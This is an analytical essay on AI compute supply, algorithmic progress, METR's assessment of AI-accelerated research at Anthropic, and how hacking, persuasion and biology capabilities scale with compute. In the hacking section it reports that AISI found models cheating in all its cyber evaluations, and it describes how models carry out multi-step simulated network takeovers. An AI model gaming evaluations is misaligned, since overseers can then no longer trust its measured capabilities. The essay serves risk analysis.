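At a Semafor event on November 16, 2026, Altman warned of nearly the opposite problem, a possible oversupply of chips. He said that many companies now make AI chips and that they are all negotiating with suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". For example, if OpenAI wanted a million chips next year and three chipmakers each planned to sell it 600,000, each plan might look reasonable alone, but 800,000 chips would have no buyer. Altman still expected demand for compute to grow in the long run, but he was concerned about whether supply and demand would match over shorter periods.

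A glut of chips and a shortage of memory can coexist because competing chipmakers buy from the same few memory companies. If several chipmakers have reserved memory for the same future sale, part of the apparent shortage is the same demand counted more than once. It is hard to tell how much. There was no sign of a glut in sales yet. Fakti.bg reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion, and AMD's chief executive said that demand exceeded supply. Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, had found the same confidence in demand among chip-industry sources in September.

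A glut would mostly hurt the chipmakers and make compute cheaper for the labs, but a shortage of credit would hurt the labs, because some of the companies they rent from borrow heavily to buy chips. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, had a net loss of $709 million and interest costs of $846 million in the third quarter of 2026. The net debt of IREN, a similar company, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. In October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear among the lenders who fund the boom. Nvidia is exposed too, because it expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from labs that it supports with its own balance sheet.

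Money is probably the limit that could tighten fastest. Memory makers and power companies plan their capacity years ahead, but lenders can stop making new loans within weeks. OpenAI alone expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, and capital spending already takes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Labs can also raise money from shareholders. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported in November that Anthropic was about to list on Nasdaq, while OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026.

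### The AI 2027 forecast

One way to check how much these limits have slowed the buildout so far is to compare it with a forecast from April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean projected that compute would grow about 2.25 times a year because chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories would make 1.65 times as many. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the bottlenecks in 2025, to remain so.

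| | Forecast in April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leading lab's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI, reported) |
| Leading lab's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI, planned) |
| World AI data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |
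| Leading lab's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's forecast) |

The hardware forecast has held up well, and spending has exceeded it. Dean's total is cumulative chip production, so the 20 million sold is the fairer comparison. To get from there to 100 million by the end of 2027, the total must grow about 2.2 times a year. In May, before the autumn's memory and credit problems, Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million by year's end, compared with Dean's 40 million. Growth could therefore fall well short of tripling and still meet the forecast.

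Dean based this part of the forecast on the supply chain, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the scenario. Dean warned that the later sections, on how a lab would use its chips and how many superintelligent AIs it could run, depend far more on the rapid progress that *AI 2027* assumes. An accurate chip count is therefore little evidence that AI will automate research by 2027.

Individual training runs seem to have grown more slowly than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the leading lab would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's list up to September 2025, used about half the compute forecast for May 2025. Labs may have trained larger models since then, but outsiders have had little information about the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

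## How much of recent progress is due to compute, and whether AI-run research needs more of it

In the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold. The labs also found better model designs, training text and training methods, so the extra compute explains only part of the improvement. Researchers call the rest algorithmic progress, or software progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

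If software matters most, a lab could keep improving its models on the chips it already has, and AI systems that do research could speed up that work without a new data center. If new methods help mostly at larger scale, those AI systems would eventually run short of compute.

### Separating compute from software

Nobody can count algorithmic progress the way one can count chips. Analysts use a scaling law to estimate how much a model should have improved from its extra compute, and they attribute whatever is left over to software. Economists measure technology in the same way, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the usual assumption as:

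C = A × T

C is capability, T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model used 10 times the old model's compute, and the old methods would have needed 30 times the old model's compute to match it, then A has tripled.

The leftover contains everything the analysts failed to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of this leftover might be better data. It also warns that relaxing some of the doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Errors in T also cause errors in A. If outsiders assume a lab used half as much compute as it did, they will wrongly credit its methods with a doubling.

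The classic estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Methods therefore became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Later estimates, most of which Cunningham and colleagues collected, vary even more. They include estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who measured small and large models separately, and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, who counted everything that goes into training.

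| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pre-training | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pre-training | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | about 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training | 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All of training | 10 times |

The share of progress attributed to compute depends heavily on which estimate of how fast methods improve one accepts. Training compute has grown about 4.2 times a year. Because gains from compute and methods multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its yearly growth factor. If methods improve 1.5 times a year, compute accounts for about 78% of the combined gain. At 3 times a year it accounts for 57%, and at 10 times, 38%.

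Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured capability without assuming anything about compute, which avoided one source of error. They fitted their scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then separated out the effect of compute, and their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

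There may not be one correct split, because some methods help large models more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws mostly on Gundlach's work, gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with scale. Here are some invented scores for a case like this:

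| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 12 |
| Large model | 20 | 35 |

Going from a small old model to a large new one adds 25 points. More compute alone would have added 10 and the new design alone 2, and the other 13 appear only when a lab has both. The Shapley value, a common way to divide such a gain, averages over the order in which the changes could have come. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes second, which averages 16.5, or 66% of the gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a split of this kind for the 2024 study, attributing 60% to 95% of the gains to compute and data and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The averaging is fair but still a convention, and a lab missing one of the two ingredients would have lost much more of the gain than that ingredient's share suggests.

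### Frontier models and small models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split the credit further. They wanted to know whether leading companies have private techniques that others lack. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and fitted this formula:

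ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures how much better one company does than others with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the left side of the equation, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

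Everything else can therefore be expressed in units of compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the actual compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.7 factors of ten from compute and 0.9 from shared progress, so compute contributed about four times as much. In the paper's own breakdown, which includes the developer and model terms, compute accounts for 77% of the best early model's performance and 88% of the best late model's.

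The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high for the frontier as a whole. The early and late periods are at most two and a half years apart, and compute growing 5-fold a year would have increased only 56-fold in that time. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, so GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, within the early period, was presumably missing. If compute grew 50-fold instead and the 7.5-fold figure for software stays the same, compute's share of the combined gain falls from about 81% to 66%, and software's rises from about 19% to 34%.

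The study also mostly misses the shift to reasoning models. Its best late model was GPT-4.5, which ranks below o1 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models after an initial jump. Labs adopted reasoning models around the time they increased reinforcement learning and inference compute, so it is hard to tell which contributed most. A formula that counts only pre-training compute would attribute all these gains to software, though some came from using chips in other ways.

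Software mattered much more for modest abilities. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models that could score 15% on the exam after correcting for guessing, a level first passed in January 2023. The compute needed to reach that level fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

Some of that saving relied on other people's compute. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large "teacher" model, and the small model's compute total then excludes the teacher's. The 8,000-fold figure also comes from picking the model that passed with the least compute, which favors outliers. Even after adjusting for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. But even the 50-fold figure shows that the compute needed to match last year's models can fall quickly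 while the best models keep using more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These studies rely on public data, which became scarce after early 2025. The best evidence for 2026 is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, a period in which Amodei publicly called for slower progress. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

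METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

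The result depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Its published estimate, in the technical description of the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

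METR also estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI assistance, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's speed of progress. If that speed rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or 38% of the current speed. The other 62% comes from everything else, including human researchers and growing compute.

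Direct measures of how much AI helps are weaker. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the code figure still implies that researchers more than doubled their output, though some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

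METR was more confident about compute, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. Growing compute can still contribute to progress without explaining why progress sped up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growing training compute adds 6 points of capability a year both before and after October 2025, while everything else goes from adding 4 points a year to adding 13. Progress speeds up from 10 points a year to 19, and compute explains none of the increase. But if the lab stopped adding compute, it would lose nearly a third of its progress, and more if its new methods work best at large scale.

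The finding also covers only training compute, but running AI assistants takes compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants rose 100-fold in six months. Part of what METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on compute that Anthropic bought for its assistants or moved from other uses, though no comparable figure is public for Anthropic.

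Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this and wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some reassurance about the direction of METR's finding, but readers still have to trust METR about the size of the effect.

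METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. METR's estimate could also be too low if labs automate more of their research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

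### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model will be better and may speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if the lab added no researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if:

a × b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Here a is how much algorithms improve in the long run when research effort grows, b is how much research effort grows when AI capability grows, and c is how much capability grows when algorithms improve.

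They estimate a at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, c is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. So b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding assistants didn't clearly help. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that comes to 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The product of the three elasticities is then a little under 0.6. An initial 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to another of nearly 6%, then about 3%, and so on until the gains died out.

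The paper calls this a rough calculation, and the uncertainty about past algorithmic progress is large enough to reverse its answer. The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for all of training, *a* doubles to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% figure. With Gundlach's estimate of 2.5 times a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

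The 9% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect b to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. They published in September, before METR's report. METR's polls suggest the newest internal model doubled the productivity staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were true of research as a whole, the gain would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model was less than about five points better. But METR's doubts about those polls also apply here.

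A deeper problem is that the model treats compute and algorithms as interchangeable. In an appendix, the paper contrasts C = A × T with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a lab has methods it lacks the compute to use, and capability stays at T × T until T grows. The two formulas agree at first and then diverge:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
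|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the algorithms ten times better. Under A × T, capability rises tenfold and would keep rising as long as they found improvements. Under the alternative, capability doesn't change until compute doubles in the fourth row. It then quadruples, because the lab can also use more of the methods it already had.

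The fourth row also shows how an attribution study could go wrong. An analyst who believes C = A × T would calculate A as C/T. In the last column, C/T rises from 10 in the third row to 20 in the fourth, so the analyst would report that algorithms had become twice as good, even though nobody had discovered anything new. Epoch AI suspects that a milder version of this has happened in practice, and that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a handful of methods that work better with more compute.

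The truth is probably somewhere between the two formulas. Gundlach's estimates support this, because progress was slower for small models than for frontier ones but didn't stop. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found methods suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. A lab with fixed compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute, would have good reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as university researchers already do. We don't know how many such methods exist, so the past record can't rule out fast progress on fixed compute.

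### Whether research compute is a bottleneck

Labs use most of their research compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute this way in 2024. If AI systems produce ten times as many ideas but a lab can test only as many as before, most of the ideas will wait to be tested.

Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and coding and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, a 1.8-fold speedup. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. METR's figure of 1.9 fits a lab that has nearly reached such a limit and, equally well, a lab with no such limit where AI is just beginning to help.

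METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. I.J. Good had earlier argued that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he didn't consider such bottlenecks because he assumed that designing better machines takes only intelligence.

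People who doubt that compute will hold research back can argue that a lab gets more out of the same chips when its AI picks more promising experiments. Anthropic compared its models with its human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI has also shifted research compute to coding assistants, which suggests that it values their extra work more than other uses of those chips.

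Part of the evidence on the other side comes from AI agents working alone. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. More inference compute didn't help the agents much once they had used up the easy ideas, so in this experiment a lack of good ideas limited their progress.

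That is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, where people mostly use AI as an assistant and still direct the research, but it suggests that the speedup would shrink if the human contribution became the limit. Data could also become a limit, particularly for skills that are hard to check automatically. A lab's models might then improve quickly at coding and mathematics, and on the benchmarks that measure them, but more slowly at everything else.

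Nobody has good measurements of how well AI labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how labs responded to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. A lab could do this in a week, but it might not publish the answers.

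### Using AI to get more chips

If compute becomes the bottleneck, AI could help remove it by designing chips that each do more work, or by helping run chip production so that factories make more of them. Both create a feedback loop, because the extra compute would train a more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this hardware side to future work, but the delays in supply give a rough idea of how slow this loop would be.

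Better chip designs would probably help sooner, since they can use existing factories. But engineers still have to test a design, have it manufactured and install the chips, and the improvement reaches only new chips. If AI doubled the pace at which price-performance improves, from 30% a year to 69%, then after a year each dollar would buy 30% more compute than it otherwise would have. A lab that had quadrupled its compute in that year would have bought three-quarters of its total during the year, so the faster improvement would make that total at most about 22% larger. That gain is small next to the quadrupling itself, and it would take a year plus however long design and manufacturing took.

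Expanding production would take longer, because a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years at current speeds. AI might shorten this by planning construction or finding faults in production, but the many specialized suppliers that a factory depends on would all have to expand too.

Labs already benefit from a simpler financial loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and the revenue pays for more compute. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Labs can use that money to buy a larger share of existing chips almost at once, but the world's supply can't grow faster than factories and power plants allow.

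Anthropic finished three training runs in about four months, so software gains can be used in the next model within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. If progress on fixed compute stalls, as in the second formula, a software-driven acceleration could last for a while and then slow to the pace of chip production. If AI could plan and run a new factory in 2028, that factory would produce its first chips in 2032 or 2033 at today's construction times.

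## Whether dangerous abilities in particular grow with compute

A higher score on a capability index is only indirect evidence of danger. To find out whether compute increases dangerous abilities, someone has to test those abilities directly at different amounts of compute.

Few studies test whether dangerous abilities grow with compute. The most convincing ones vary the compute given to the same model and record what changes. Others compare existing models, which can show that a dangerous ability and compute rose together but not that compute was the cause, because larger models usually also have better training data and methods.

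### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and records its progress throughout. The results at 10 million and 100 million tokens can therefore come from the same attempt, with only the inference compute differing.

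More compute made a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

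A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by that much fairly often. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also took over a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

Some models gained much more from extra tokens than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had leveled off, probably because it couldn't do the later steps. The newer Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

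AISI also has shorter tasks that each test one hacking skill. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on these tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt.

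Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a twentyfold increase in compute, also let the best models complete longer tasks. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours of a human expert's work to 14.

A weak model can't necessarily catch up this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with ones that anyone can download. A 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether the downloadable models stall because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan.

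The evidence on training compute is only a correlation. At a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Extra inference can't explain that, so the models themselves had improved. But they differed in training data and methods as well as compute, and AISI didn't separate their effects. AISI's reading of METR's data gives a similar doubling time for ordinary software work, 4.2 months. Hacking therefore seems to have improved at about the same pace as programming in general, as one would expect if most of the skill is shared. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

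All these tests were easier than attacking a well-run company. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some scores may overstate what the models can do. I would be surprised if cheating explained the whole effect of extra tokens, but results from a defended network would be much more informative.

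### Persuasion

The main evidence on persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The researchers compared 17 base models whose training compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

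Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). An average conversation moved people by about 9 points, so the gain is real but modest. The main weakness of this comparison is that developers post-train their models differently, so the researchers also gave a group of open models identical post-training. The gain in that group was 1.83 points. They didn't train one model at several levels of compute, but this comes much closer to doing so than comparing finished products does.

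Among models that their own developers had post-trained, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, but it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

One can use the figure of 1.59 points to convert other improvements into the training compute that would predict the same gain:

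| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10 times |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | about 30 times |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 | about 30 times |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | about 160 times |

The figures in the last column are rough. The GPT-4o figure ranges from about 44 to nearly 2,000 times across the interval. But an instruction that requires almost no compute raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the owners of the largest models will have persuasive AI. Picking the best reply made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

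That method still uses compute, however, because the model has to write at least 12 replies at every turn and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, has to score them. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, but part of the gain comes from using more inference compute. The method also added much less, about 0.6 points, to models from the leading developers.

Later work mostly supports a link between model size and persuasiveness. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more persuasive, but the listener was another language model. The paper also compared existing models, so it adds little to what the experiments with people had found.

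In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

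The 2026 experiments didn't vary training compute, but they varied how much the AI wrote and how fast. Removing the AI's advantage in length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by more than the 3.2 points that the 2025 results would predict from a hundredfold increase in training compute. The AI normally wrote about 290 words per reply, and both sets of experiments suggest that it persuades largely by supplying a lot of information. Writing that much takes inference compute, though very little compared with a hacking attempt. This way of persuading also depends on people reading it all, which paid study participants may be more willing to do than voters.

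### Biology

Models with more general capability also tend to know more about dangerous biology. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported a correlation across existing models between general capability and scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. This is unsurprising, since a model that remembers more biology will normally remember more of the dangerous parts too.

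Developers can weaken the link between compute and dangerous abilities by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this approach was effective and selective in openly available protein models, but that further training might undo it.

It is much less clear how much such knowledge helps someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

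The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. Participants succeeded most often at growing cells. More of the AI group managed this (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of significance.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. I read this as weak evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices a small benefit, and fairly good evidence that they didn't give them a huge one.

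The trial didn't vary compute or compare weaker models with stronger ones. Its closest evidence comes from within the AI group, where people who used more tokens per session weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

An AI's higher test score may not lead to more harm, because causing harm takes more than knowledge. Suppose a novice with the internet finds a correct plan 80% of the time and can carry out a correct plan in the laboratory 8% of the time. The novice's chance of success is 6.4%. An AI that always supplies a correct plan would score perfectly on a test of plans but raise that chance to only 8%. To raise it further, the AI would have to improve the novice's laboratory work.

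The person also has to ask the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Experts write clear questions for a benchmark, but the novices had to work out what they didn't know. They got usable instructions for growing cells but often got wrong answers on a harder task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in seeing how to do things.

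This is only partly reassuring. Better models might coach people through hands-on work, and someone with laboratory training might gain more from the same advice than a novice would. The trial also tested models that the labs have since surpassed several times.

### Why the fields differ, and the missing experiment

Of the three fields, hacking has the clearest evidence that more compute gives a model more dangerous ability. AISI suggests this is because extra inference helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacking agent usually finds out within seconds whether an attempt succeeded, and can try something else if it didn't. A persuader can't see directly whether someone's opinion has changed, and a novice may wait days to learn whether cells have survived. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, had stopped improving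 within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The persuasion results fit this explanation, because choosing among replies helped once the researchers had a model that could predict changes of opinion. If the explanation is right, more inference compute could also become useful in biology once someone can predict experimental results well enough. But nobody has tested persuasion or laboratory assistance across a wide range of token budgets, so the difference between the fields could also come from how researchers have studied them.

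No study has isolated the effect of training compute on a dangerous ability at the frontier. Doing so would take a series of models built with the same data and methods but different amounts of training, all tested on the same hacking tasks. Labs already train series of small models to fit scaling laws, so they could run this experiment at modest cost. The small models would fail to take over a whole network, but the number of steps they completed would still show a trend. Without such an experiment, we can't say how much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from compute.

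We also don't know how well inference compute can replace training compute in an attack. For general capability, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to match the original. If this applied to The Last Ones, a task that takes the original model 30 million tokens would take the other model 750 million. The real figure is probably higher, because MIRI also finds that larger models get more out of each token on long, hard tasks. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model AISI had tested by July, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens, so we don't know whether 750 million would have got it any further.

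## Whether stored hardware could cause a sudden jump

A new chip factory takes years to build, so even a very capable AI couldn't quickly add much to the world's supply of compute. It might not need to if enough chips already existed. A hardware overhang is a stock of compute that AI could use but doesn't yet. When AI starts using it, capability could jump instead of growing steadily.

People use the word "overhang" for several situations in which compute could go into training but doesn't. Companies may have the money for a much larger training run but see no point in it, chips may be busy with other work, or chips may accumulate while a law or agreement forbids large training runs. These situations differ greatly in how much compute is available and how fast a lab could use it.

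### Unspent money

Andy Jones described the first kind in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so a model 100 times larger would have cost them about 1% of that. The cheapest chips of the day could also, in principle, have done the same work for a fortieth of the price. Jones concluded that existing budgets could support another 100- to 1,000-fold increase, and feared that Google and Facebook would start such projects within months.

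One commenter explained that Google's AI labs could easily afford the compute but hadn't spent the money because, unlike OpenAI, they didn't believe that simply making models bigger would work.

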